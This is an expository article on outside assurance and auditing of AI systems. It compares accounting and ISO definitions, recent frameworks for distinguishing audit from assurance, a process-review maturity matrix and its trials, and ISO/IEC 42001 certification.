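# Third-Party AI Assurance and AI Audits: Independence, Scope and What Each Can Certify

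## What an outside assessor does, and the basic terms

An outside assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a check of that system, or of the company behind it, by people who do not work for the company. The person or body doing the check is the assessor. Companies, governments and laws use several names for this work, including assurance, audit, evaluation and certification, and writers on AI disagree about how these differ. Accountants and standards bodies defined most of the terms before anyone applied them to AI, so this section starts with their definitions.

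Outside assessment exists because most people who depend on an AI system cannot check it themselves. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, gives the example of a large company that uses software to screen résumés. The company wants to know that the software will not systematically favour or reject members of protected groups, but AI developers rarely open their proprietary software to such checks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. A rejected applicant knows even less than the employer. A regulator who receives the developer's own test results cannot tell from them which tests the developer left out.

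A developer can test its own product and can see material that outsiders can't. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on technology policy, acknowledged this in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) and added that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and they often keep the results private. Forcing them to publish may not help, since a company that expects others to read its results has a reason to look less hard for problems.

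The terms matter more than usual in December 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Their agreement follows a voluntary White House accord in September that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

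### The parts of an assurance engagement

Assurance is work that gives someone justified confidence in a claim. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, sets out how to do it in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard covers assurance on almost anything, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law, except past financial information. The IAASB published it with a framework that also covers financial audits and lists five elements of assurance: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

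When an assessor examines a company's annual accounts, the company's management is the responsible party, meaning the party answerable for what is being examined. The shareholders and banks who will use the accounts to make decisions are the intended users. The assessor, whom the standard calls the practitioner, is the third party and cannot also be either of the others. Management may be one of the intended users but not the only one, so a study that a company commissions solely for its own use falls outside the ordinary definition of assurance.

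The party that hires the assessor is called the engaging party. It can be a regulator, a legislature or the users, but very often it is the responsible party. The standard allows a company to hire its own assessor, provided the assessor meets ethical rules on independence at least as demanding as those of the accountancy profession.

In the kettle company's case, the subject matter is its financial position, performance and cash flows. The accounts are the result of measuring the subject matter, and the standard calls them "subject matter information". The distinction matters because a clean opinion concerns whether the accounts describe the company's condition without material misstatement (an error or omission large enough to matter to the people relying on them). A company close to bankruptcy can therefore receive one. Similarly, an AI developer that accurately stated that its model failed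 a third of its safety tests could get a clean opinion on that statement, which would not mean the model was safe.

With financial accounts, the company does the measuring and the assessor checks the result, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the assessor also does the measuring. An AI developer might publish figures on bias and hire an assessor to check them, or it might have the assessor run the bias tests. The developer can't turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by signing a statement that takes responsibility for the assessor's numbers.

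Criteria are the benchmarks the assessor judges against. For accounts, they come from a financial reporting framework. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and to be available to the intended users. The choice of criteria can change the conclusion. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of customers who buy again within three months. These measures could give opposite results for the same customers.

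*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that finding suitable criteria is the hardest part of AI assurance. Shea Brown runs an AI audit firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point still holds. An assessor can audit the claim that a hiring system's selection rates for different demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance, but not the claim that the system is fair. Accountants work mostly with criteria that recognised bodies have issued, whereas AI assessors mostly use criteria developed for the particular engagement and must satisfy themselves that those criteria are suitable. Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a system, ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole system.

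Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. To gather it, the assessor may ask questions, inspect documents, watch a process, redo a calculation or seek confirmation from outsiders. The assessor must weigh evidence that contradicts the company's claim as well as evidence that supports it, and also asks the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. An assessor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

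Few accountants can judge a machine-learning system without help, so assessors of AI are likely to rely on technical specialists. Assessors may use these specialists but remain solely responsible for the conclusion. Amended rules on using outside experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB (2026).

The written report states the criteria, the level of assurance and each side's responsibilities, summarises the work and gives the conclusion. Where necessary, it also describes limits that more work could not remove. For example, a finding that a company's internal controls worked last year does not show that they will work next year, because conditions change and people stop following procedures.

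Brown shows how the roles might be divided in an AI case. The developer is the responsible party, a specialist technical firm does the measuring, and a regulator or corporate customer engages the assessor and relies on the report.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

There is always some risk that an assessor will give a clean opinion on a claim that is materially wrong. The assessor cannot influence part of that risk, because some subjects are more prone to error than others and a company's own controls may not catch the errors. The rest is the chance that the assessor's procedures miss something. The accounting standards recognise two levels of assurance, which differ in how far the assessor has reduced the overall risk.

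Reasonable assurance is the higher level. The assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion until it is acceptably low and then states a positive opinion, typically "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with a given law. The opinion gives high confidence but not certainty, because assessors test samples, controls sometimes fail, and much of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

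Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and leaves more risk of a wrong conclusion. The assessor typically reports that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied. The assessor might rely mainly on questioning staff and checking whether figures move in plausible directions, and might test few controls or none. The figures might be quarterly totals, where a fuller engagement would use monthly ones. For reasonable assurance, the assessor must examine the design of the relevant controls and confirm, by more than asking the staff in charge, that the company has put them into practice.

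The negative wording can be equally true of an assessor who looked hard and one who barely looked. The IAASB accepts that limited assurance covers a wide range, from work likely to raise users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance. The level can't ordinarily be expressed as a number, so the report must describe the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. A reader who skips the description of the procedures learns very little. Still, an assessor who finds signs of a material misstatement must keep investigating until the matter is settled. An assessor who set out to give reasonable assurance also may not switch to limited assurance because they could not get the evidence.

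At either level, the assessor can give something other than a clean conclusion. A qualified conclusion is clean "except for" a stated problem. An adverse conclusion means the claim is wrong in a way that is both material and pervasive. A disclaimer means the assessor could not get enough evidence to reach any conclusion.

Agreed-upon procedures are a different service and give no assurance. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the client and the assessor agree on a list of steps, and the assessor carries them out and reports the results. Suppose a bank asks someone to compare forty of the kettle company's unpaid invoices with its ledger. The report might record that thirty-eight matched and two did not. The bank must then decide for itself whether the company is a good credit risk. According to the IAASB's page on the standard, regulators,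 funding bodies and creditors use such reports.

Findings of this kind must be facts that another assessor would be expected to reproduce by following the same steps. This is harder with an AI model because its answers can vary between runs. The parties would need to agree on the prompts, the number of runs and the scoring rule in advance, or two assessors could follow the same instructions and report different facts.

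The client, not the assessor, vouches that the steps suit the purpose. The assessor must state in the report that the assessor makes no representation on that point and that further steps might have brought other matters to light. An assessor who is aware that the steps are inappropriate, for example because the client picked them to bias the reader's decision, must turn the job down. The international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for this work, though national rules or a contract may, and the assessor must state in the report whether an independence requirement applied.

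The IAASB also warns against describing such findings with words like "audit", "assurance" or "we certify", which can lead readers to expect an opinion. Some jurisdictions restrict such terms by law. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the accounting software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that the company calls its document an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term.

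### First, second and third parties

ISO and the IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, set out the vocabulary of product safety in *Conformity assessment* (2020). They define conformity assessment as showing whether something meets stated requirements, and they classify the work by who does it.

A kettle company that tests its own kettle is carrying out a first-party assessment. If a chain of shops tests a sample before placing an order, that is a second-party assessment, because the chain has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessment is done by a laboratory that neither makes the kettle nor has a user's interest in it.

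An outside consultant whom the kettle company hires and controls is still doing first-party work. Under the standard, consumer groups and product regulators are second parties because they represent users' interests. A regulator that tests an AI model to protect the public would therefore be a second party, even if its ties to the developer were distant.

ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another's control or authority) from impartiality (objectivity about the result). A laboratory that no kettle maker controls is independent of them, but it may not be impartial if its director owns shares in one.

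None of this matches the accountants' three-party relationship, although the words are similar. In that relationship, the responsible party and the users can belong to the same organisation, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about information from the executives it oversees.

### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by following a set procedure. For example, a technician might measure how hot a kettle's handle gets after five minutes of boiling. The result may be just a temperature, with no pass or fail judgment.

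Inspection includes a verdict. The inspector examines the kettle and determines whether it conforms, either to detailed requirements, such as a maximum length of cord, or to general ones, such as the absence of edges that could injure someone. The general kind calls for professional judgement. An audit, in the same vocabulary, gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand, and its object might be the factory's quality system instead of any single kettle. (To an accountant, an audit is one kind of assurance.)

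Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. If the kettle company makes the statement itself, it is called a declaration, so an AI developer that announces it has "certified" its own model is misusing the term. A certificate applies only within its scope, so one that covers a single model of kettle doesn't cover the rest of the range. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee by itself. The issuer can repeat the checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements.

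Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. An accreditation body grants it after examining the assessor. That body's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation is not direct evidence about any product the assessor examines, and it covers only the activities for which it was granted. A laboratory accredited for electrical safety has not shown that it can measure bias in hiring software. For AI, the criteria for accrediting outside assessors were still evolving when Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation published *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the difficulties of AI assurance.

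## Competing ways of separating assurance from audit

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), is the most explicit recent attempt to separate AI assurance from AI audit. It names three differences. An audit looks at an AI system's outcomes, while assurance also looks at the process that produced them. An audit mostly happens after the system is in use, while assurance runs from the first idea to monitoring after release. An audit is also more punitive, because the auditor looks for faults and broken rules, whereas an assurance provider works with the people involved to reduce risks.

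Kim and colleagues describe audits as "one (albeit major) element" of assurance. For software that screens résumés, an auditor would run tests once an employer was using it and report, for example, that it rejected too many older applicants. An assurance provider would start much earlier, perhaps by asking whether recruiters needed the software at all, and would later review the training data and test results, suggesting changes at each stage. The assurance provider would also run the auditor's tests.

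They hedge two of the differences, saying that audits happen "primarily" after deployment and that assurance is "often" more constructive. Their own materials also show overlap between the two. The definition of AI audits that they quote has auditors giving recommendations as well as findings. Their assurance report includes a grade for systems that fall short of baseline industry expectations, and they ask the assessor to check whether the system complies with relevant regulations.

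### The accounting analogy

Kim and colleagues borrow the distinction from business accounting. They write that an audit in that field checks a company's statements and records for accuracy, while assurance examines the processes behind the records, for instance by gathering feedback from employees and looking at quality controls. They cite a 2023 blog post on an accounting firm's website. The bodies that write and explain accounting standards describe the distinction differently.

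A financial audit is a type of assurance engagement, and ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists it as one. According to a footnote in the IAASB's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), when the subject is past financial information, accountants call a reasonable-assurance engagement an audit and a limited-assurance engagement a review. This usage defines an audit by its subject and the level of assurance it gives, so on a strict reading, no one can "audit" a hiring tool, which is not past financial information.

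Examining processes doesn't distinguish assurance from audit either. The IAASB (2021) lists systems and processes among the things an assurance engagement can examine, along with financial performance, physical characteristics such as a facility's capacity, and behaviour such as a company's human resources practices. An accountant could therefore give assurance on an outcome alone or a process alone.

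Audits also examine processes in depth. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, covers audits of internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company relies on to keep its accounts accurate. The auditor examines these controls together with the accounts. The auditor also judges whether management's operating style supports good controls and whether top managers have sound ethical values, which is close to the observation of organisational behaviour that Kim and colleagues assign to assurance. An auditor can find a material weakness in the controls even when the accounts contain no material error. With evidence that the controls work well, the auditor can ordinarily check the accounts less.

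Some of this process auditing already covers AI. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, noted that Japanese law did not require an audit specifically for AI. But if a company used AI to prepare its financial statements, its auditor would have to check the design and operation of any material controls around that AI.

Financial auditors also give advice, or at least clients came to expect it. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates this change to the 1980s. Auditors had originally compared past transactions with a baseline. With the rise of risk-based auditing, they began to assess a company's processes to prevent problems, and to advise management on improving those processes, whatever the effect on their independence.

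The analogy with financial auditing works better for timing, because an auditor gives an opinion on accounts for a period that has already ended, and on controls as of a set date. But the contrast with assurance is still weak. According to the IAASB, the subject of an assurance engagement can relate to a single point in time or cover a period. Its definition doesn't require the assessor to follow the thing examined from beginning to end.

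Kim and colleagues chose the word deliberately, which answers much of this. They acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for broad reviews that run from design to deployment, but they prefer "assurance" because it suggests something proactive, aimed at improvement and possibly voluntary, while "audit" suggests an inspection that outsiders demand or that follows a failure. They call this a normative shift, because they want companies to treat evaluation as continuing work on the system.

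If that is the reason for the choice, it doesn't depend on accountants using the words in the same way. It also makes some practical sense, because a problem is usually cheaper to fix before release. But accountants reserve "assurance" for work that ends in a conclusion for outside readers, and the IAASB treats consulting, which is generally only for the client's benefit, as a separate service. A reader who knows this may expect an independent opinion when a company has only received a year of advice. Calling the work "assurance" may not win companies over, either. One of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

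### Where "audit" gets its punitive sound

The idea that audits exist to find fault has a source outside accounting, in the audit studies that social scientists have run since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination that is hard to see in any single case. Mökander gives the example of a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, varying only whether the name sounded white or black. The résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Researchers have since used similar methods on AI. A 2018 study found that systems for classifying gender from photographs were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

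Many audit studies come from a tradition of activist research that aims to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. Companies hire professional auditors to produce comfort, a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Safety auditors, who examine workplaces and airlines, mainly try to assess and improve an organisation's safety culture. So Kim and colleagues' third difference fits one of these three traditions behind AI auditing well and the other two badly.

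Mökander uses the word "audit" for every kind of assessment and classifies audits by what the assessor examines. A technology-oriented audit looks at the properties and capabilities of an AI system, typically by feeding it different inputs and assessing the outputs. A process-oriented audit looks at how the provider governs its work and manages quality. He thinks effective auditing needs both, and complains that researchers working on one seldom talk to those working on the other.

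Kim and colleagues equate their "audit" with Mökander's technology-oriented audit, and their "assurance" with the technology-oriented and process-oriented kinds together. This leaves no name for a review of process alone, which is awkward because such reviews are common in other fields and are sometimes all that a company will agree to.

### Drawing the line somewhere else

Like accountants, ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit rules for AI, treats audit as a type of assurance, but it gives its own reason for doing so. Its *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021) describes an audit as applying binary rules written by a third party, so that the auditor can say conclusively whether a system complies. It describes assurance as a "slightly softer version of the same service" that can also use guidelines that leave more to judgment, such as the OECD's AI principles.

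Other writers would audit against the OECD's principles. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) follows Mökander in classifying audits as ethical, legal or technical according to the baseline the assessor uses, and it includes those principles among the baselines for an ethical audit. One team could therefore call a review an audit while another called it only assurance.

An accountant would also object to the idea that assurance can use looser criteria than an audit. The IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria for either. A financial audit is stricter than a review because it involves more work, while the accounting rules are the same in both.

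Carrier and Brown are more convincing when they separate both services from advice. They say anyone providing an audit or assurance must be independent of the client, carry liability for a false statement of compliance and write a report for the public. Someone who helps the client solve problems, trains its staff or tailors its procedures is doing assessment or consulting. ForHumanity trains and certifies AI auditors, so it has an interest in strict definitions, but this distinction is close to the one the IAASB draws between assurance and consulting. Much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance would not qualify under the IAASB's distinction.

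Practising accountants have not settled how assurance differs from audit. Danielle Supkis Cheek told the Journal of Accountancy that "assurance over AI" was a better name than "AI audit", because "AI audit" could be confused with a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. Her reason does not concern process, timing or punishment. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, expected engagements on how a system functions to be more likely at its developer, and engagements at the businesses using it to focus more on governance. Neither of them gave these two kinds of engagement separate names.

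*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides assurance itself by the kind of question the assessor is trying to answer. In compliance assurance, which includes business audits and certification, the assessor compares a system with an existing standard. In risk assurance, the assessor asks more openly how the system works and what harm it might do, and so has to decide where to look. Risk assurance includes impact assessments and red teaming, in which people play the system's adversary to find its weaknesses.

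The CDEI also put "bias audits" under risk assurance, because it was thinking of the social science method of submitting matched applications and comparing the responses. That classification holds only until a law or a client sets a tolerance for differences in selection rates, at which point the same test becomes a compliance check. The CDEI was aware of this problem and named the shortage of accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance for AI.

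*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) joins the two words. Its six authors, including Shea Brown, all worked at BABL AI, the audit firm Brown runs. The paper defines a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as New York City's law on bias audits for hiring tools. It treats assurance as what the public gets from the assessor's audit.

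In a criterion audit, the assessor can test the system directly, or the company can do the testing and the assessor can examine its evidence, along with the procedures, policies and institutional structures behind it. Lam and colleagues favour the second route, so their audits routinely cover process. They distinguish audits, which must end in a determination such as pass or fail, from risk assessments, which can end in an open list of concerns. This is roughly the CDEI's division with different labels.

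*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination, and assurance as the confidence it yields, which can be higher or lower, rather than a kind of examination. The paper is about the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. For smaller pieces of work, it uses "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing a property of a model and "verification" to mean confirming a particular claim.

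Their audits cover almost everything that Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance. The assessor looks at governance and safety culture, interviews staff, examines systems before and after release, keeps monitoring them and includes recommendations in the report. The two papers came out within six months of each other in 2026, and a reader who assumed they used "audit" in the same sense would misread much of the second.

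### The same two jobs under each scheme

Suppose an outside firm does two jobs for the maker of a résumé screener. In the first, it runs a single bias test on the finished product and reports whether selection rates stay within a tolerance set in advance. In the second, it spends a year with the team building the next version. It checks how the team works and how the software performs against a published list of practices, and recommends changes every quarter. The table applies each scheme's definitions to these two jobs.

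| Scheme | One-off bias test | Year-long review of development |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Audit | Assurance |
| Carrier and Brown | Audit, if the tolerance is a third party's binary rule and the firm meets the other conditions | Assessment or consulting, because of the quarterly advice |
| CDEI | Compliance assurance, though "bias audit" is on its list of risk assurance methods | Compliance assurance for the listed practices, risk assurance for any wider search for problems |
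| Mökander | Technology-oriented audit | Process-oriented audit with a technology-oriented part |
| Lam and colleagues | Criterion audit, if the firm is independent and qualified and publishes the criteria and results | Criterion audit only if it also ends in a verdict and the advice leaves the firm free of conflicts |
| Brundage and colleagues | Evaluation, or verification if the maker had claimed to meet the tolerance | Audit, if the firm has deep access to non-public information |
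| IAASB | Assurance if the firm gives a conclusion, agreed-upon procedures if it only reports figures | Assurance if the firm gives a conclusion, with the advice as separate consulting |

Only Kim and colleagues call the first job an audit and the second one assurance. Brundage and colleagues come close to the reverse.

Most of the "ifs" in the table concern facts that someone could check, and these mark the real differences. It matters whether the assessor looked at behaviour or process, because a bias test won't show that nobody asked recruiters what they needed, and selection rates can't be measured through interviews. It also matters whether the work happened once or continued, because Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as the system changes. An assessor can reach a verdict against a fixed standard,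 while an open search may find a problem that the standard's writers never thought of. A conclusion meant for outsiders is also a different product from advice meant for the client, even if the same people write both.

These features don't have to occur in the combinations Kim and colleagues describe. A regulator could examine a company's development process after an accident and fine it for what it found. That assessment would be retrospective, punitive and about process, which makes it hard to call assurance in their sense. A developer could also ask an outside firm to run a bias test on an early prototype purely to improve it, which is hard to call an audit. Neither would be odd. How punitive an assessment is also depends less on the assessor's method than on who receives the findings and what they can do with them.

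The remaining disagreement, over whether "audit" or "assurance" is the broader category, is about terminology and doesn't matter as long as the report describes what the assessor did.

### Neither word identifies the assessor

Neither "assurance" nor "audit" necessarily implies an outsider. Accountants' definitions come closest to requiring one. The AICPA defines assurance services as independent professional services that improve information for decision makers, according to EBSCO's *Assurance Services*. Yet the IAASB lets an internal auditor who is not independent of the organisation apply its assurance framework. The auditor must disclose the relationship prominently and leave the word "independent" out of the report's title, and the report is for restricted use.

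Internal auditors use both "audit" and "assurance" for their work. *Building a Better Auditor* (Aboagye, 2025) describes their audits as designed to assess how effective controls are within a defined scope and to give reasonable assurance. On this account, a company's own internal auditors audit a process and give the company assurance about it.

Writers on AI disagree about who counts as independent and when independence is required. Carrier and Brown count internal auditors as independent. Lam and colleagues class internal audits as self-assessment, along with work by outside contractors who lack strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. The CDEI considers independence essential for compliance assurance but not for risk assurance, where third parties may just contribute expertise. Brundage and colleagues require a third party in their definition of frontier AI auditing, but only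 "a qualified party" in their general definition of an audit.

Kim and colleagues use "third-party" in their title and explain it in a footnote as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This is a much weaker test than independence from the company and its product's users. They also say that qualified first and second parties can use their framework, and that AI audits can be internal or external. A company that announces an AI audit or AI assurance might therefore have hired a firm with no other ties to it, or used its own employees from another department.

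## Examining how a system was designed and built

A process review examines how people decided on an AI system, built it and now run it. For a résumé screener, the review can show whether the employer considered doing without the software, why the developers trained it on ten years of hiring decisions, and who would switch it off if it went wrong.

Some process reviews go back to the decision to have a system at all. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Emre Kazim, who runs the AI governance company Holistic AI, described his firm's layers of assessment. One is technical, another covers controls, documentation and responsibilities, and in a further one the company asks whether it wants the system. A review confined to controls and documents can approve a well-run project without checking whether it was needed.

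Kim and colleagues hold that assurance covers process as well as outcomes. They published a detailed template for reviewing how a system was designed and built, with interview questions and a grading rubric.

### From the decision to use AI to monitoring

Their template starts before any software exists, at a stage they call value proposition. An employer works out what problem a résumé screener should solve and whether AI would improve on current practice. Problem formulation then turns the answer into a technical task. "Find good candidates" could become "predict whom our recruiters would have interviewed" or "predict who will still work here in two years". These tasks would lead to different systems with different biases.

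The developers then collect, label and process data, for example by deciding what to do about résumés with missing dates. In statistical modelling, they choose a type of model and the measures for comparing versions. During testing and validation, someone decides whether the model performs well enough to use and which groups of people to check it on. At deployment, the model becomes part of a larger decision, in this case the recruiter's. Monitoring afterwards helps staff notice if the model gets worse.

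People who had worked on real systems told the researchers that, in practice, developers often blend these stages or go back to earlier ones. An assessor who reviews the data and moves on may therefore miss a later change to it.

### Roles, interviews and documents

The assessor begins by naming the people who fill six roles. For the résumé screener, the leaders are the executives who approved it. Designers, such as product managers, turn the business goal into a technical problem and plan how people will use the product. Developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers pilot the system, check how it performs beyond the original test data and fit it into existing workflows. The end-users are the recruiters who see its scores, and the impacted communities are the applicants and the groups that represent them. One person can hold several roles or share a role with others.

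A responsibility matrix sets these roles against the project's stages, which the researchers merge into five columns. Each cell records how much responsibility a role has at that stage, so the assessor knows whom to question about what. The researchers publish the grid empty because the right entries vary between systems. To earn the top grade for consulting people, a team must have involved each group as the matrix specifies, so a matrix that assigns end-users little responsibility makes that grade easier to get.

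The assessor then interviews each person. Everyone answers the same general questions about each stage, such as what someone in their role ought to consider and what they would change. Other questions depend on the role:

- Leaders explain which alternatives to AI they considered.
- Developers explain how they handled missing values and how the model performs for different groups.
- Deployers say how they would know when to withdraw the model.
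- End-users describe how they turn its output into a decision.
- People in impacted communities say how they think the model could affect them and how they can give the organisation their views.

Comparing different people's answers can be as useful as any single answer. For instance, developers might believe that recruiters treat the score as a rough guide, while the recruiters only look at the top twenty names.

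The assessor also collects what the researchers call artifacts: the data, the source code (including any code that analysed test results), the models and the documentation for each stage. The assessor uses the interviews to grade the process and the artifacts to grade the outcomes.

### The maturity matrix and the overall grade

A maturity matrix is a rubric that describes weaker and stronger practice in enough detail for an assessor to grade an organisation. This one has 41 subcategories, from the system's purpose to plans for responding to harm. The assessor grades each subcategory as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, once for process and once for outcome.

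One subcategory, "organizational feasibility", concerns whether the system suits the way the organisation works. Its two rows, in condensed form, are as follows.

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task today or how the system would fit in | The existing way of working is better on every relevant dimension |
| Basic | The team has considered how people do the task today and looked into one aspect of the fit, but has more to do, such as getting approval | The system suits some existing practices, but it brings major changes to workflows and doesn't fit the business well |
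| Intermediate | The team has approval for the way the system will fit in or for changing the work around it, but could have asked more people or read more documents | The system suits most existing practices and, despite major changes to workflows, still fits the business overall |
| Industry-Leading | The team has considered the fit and has approval, with no such gap | The system suits existing practices and fits the business |

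Scoring the process separately from the result lets an assessor record that a careful team produced a poor result, or that a careless one got lucky. The wording still leaves a lot to judgement. The top two process grades differ only in whether the team should have consulted more people or documents, and assessors could easily disagree about that.

The rubric also uses "outcome" in an unusual sense, to mean whatever each stage produced. Some outcome rows concern performance, such as whether the model copes with real-world conditions, while others concern the state of the records or whether a net benefit is plausible. A project can therefore earn good outcome grades at the planning stage, before anyone has built anything. In the planning and data stages, the outcome grade for consultation rises with the share of people's input that the team has *not* incorporated. This appears to be a slip,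 and the deployment stage has the correct wording.

The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. Adequate access and compliance with baseline expectations, but no evidence that the system meets best practice.
4. Adequate access and compliance with best practice and the state of the art.

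A stage gets a 1 if the assessor lacks the access to grade one of its subcategories. Otherwise, it gets a 2 if any subcategory is graded Lagging, and a 3 if the lowest grade is Basic. The system as a whole gets the grade of its weakest stage. These rules prevent a company from offsetting a dangerous gap with good work elsewhere. But all subcategories count equally, so a team that kept no records of its data processing can lower the system's grade as much as a model that fails in real conditions. The top grade is also more lenient than it sounds, because a system can get it with Intermediate grades throughout and nothing Industry-Leading.

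A company that expects a 2, which means that the system fell short, might prefer to withhold documents and take a 1. Although 1 is the lowest score, it means only that the assessor could not tell whether the system fell short.

The researchers based their "industry expectations" on two reviews of existing tools and their own experience building AI systems, so the grades compare a system with expert opinion about good practice, not with a survey of what companies do. The assessor also recommends improvements from the description of the next grade up and checks at the next visit whether the company has made them. Ideally, the assessor would visit after every stage.

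### What the trials found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. At a private firm with more than 1,000 employees, they interviewed four people about a tool that tagged business documents to speed up later work. The firm had already decommissioned it. At a public agency of similar size, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

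The document tool had gone wrong at the start. A project leader said the business had pushed for it because it wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, even though there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The tool was meant to help people with their daily work, but the team had not adequately consulted them. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". It was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. An accuracy test could have missed these problems, because a tool can tag documents correctly even if its intended users don't want it.

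In the housing project, an end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. The document project had also lost knowledge through staff turnover. The researchers concluded that if a company can afford only one review, the value-proposition stage may be the best time for it, because problems are cheaper to fix then and the people who made the decisions are still available.

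The researchers did not test the outcome half of the matrix in the trials because they did not collect the data, model results or documentation from either project. They acknowledge this and point out that outsiders often struggle to get such material. Under their rules, an assessor who obtained only interviews in a real engagement would have to give the system a 1.

The process half also warrants caution. The researchers used interviews about the document tool to help write the matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tool, so finding that tool's problems is weak evidence that it would find problems in an unfamiliar system. The housing trial is a better test of this, but members of the research team carried out both trials, so it is unclear whether another assessor would reach the same grades. The team interviewed no housing applicants, and one of the agency's staff doubted that applicants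 would understand the questions at all.

The researchers separately interviewed six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. They found the experts through their own professional networks and similar contacts, and gave each a ten-minute presentation before asking for an opinion. Most found the framework comprehensive, and the experts generally expected experienced assessors to learn it easily. Three thought mistakes could arise, for example because assessors differ in skill and judgement, and one warned that these could be "quite severe" if the system was risky. The experts were predicting, so their answers do not show how the framework works in use. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, provided part of the funding, so it is reasonable to want a test by people with no connection to the project.

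One expert considered the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI. A likely reason is that no one can evaluate a system without being clear about its exact use, as Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said at ICAEW's conference on AI assurance. A résumé screener can be compared with having recruiters read every application, but there is no single alternative to a model that millions of people use for different purposes.

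Companies that buy a model from a supplier are also hard to assess. An employer may have no access to the training data, and that alone would produce a score of 1 if the assessor applied the rules strictly. Some of the experts suggested skipping or replacing stages for such companies, or adding a role for the people who integrate a purchased model.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

The main commercial form of process review is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that ISO published in December 2023 (*Information technology*, 2023). Tim McGarr of BSI, a British standards body that sells this certification, called ISO/IEC 42001 the most widely used AI standard in 2025. European standards bodies adopted it without changes in March 2026.

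A management system here means the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs part of its business, not a piece of software. To conform, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its AI risks, and assess how its systems affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct its failings. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the maker of a résumé screener and the employer that uses it could each seek a certificate.

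The company decides which of its activities the management system covers and sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, though it must commit to meeting applicable requirements. An annex lists controls, which are measures for managing risks. The company chooses the ones it needs and gives its reasons in a "statement of applicability". ISO deliberately gives no specific guidance on management processes, and it notes that a control may not always have the intended effect.

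The certifier LRQA explains its audit in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The first visit usually takes two days. The auditors talk to top managers and read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the records of the company's internal audits. They check whether the management system is documented and whether the controls address the risks the company has identified.

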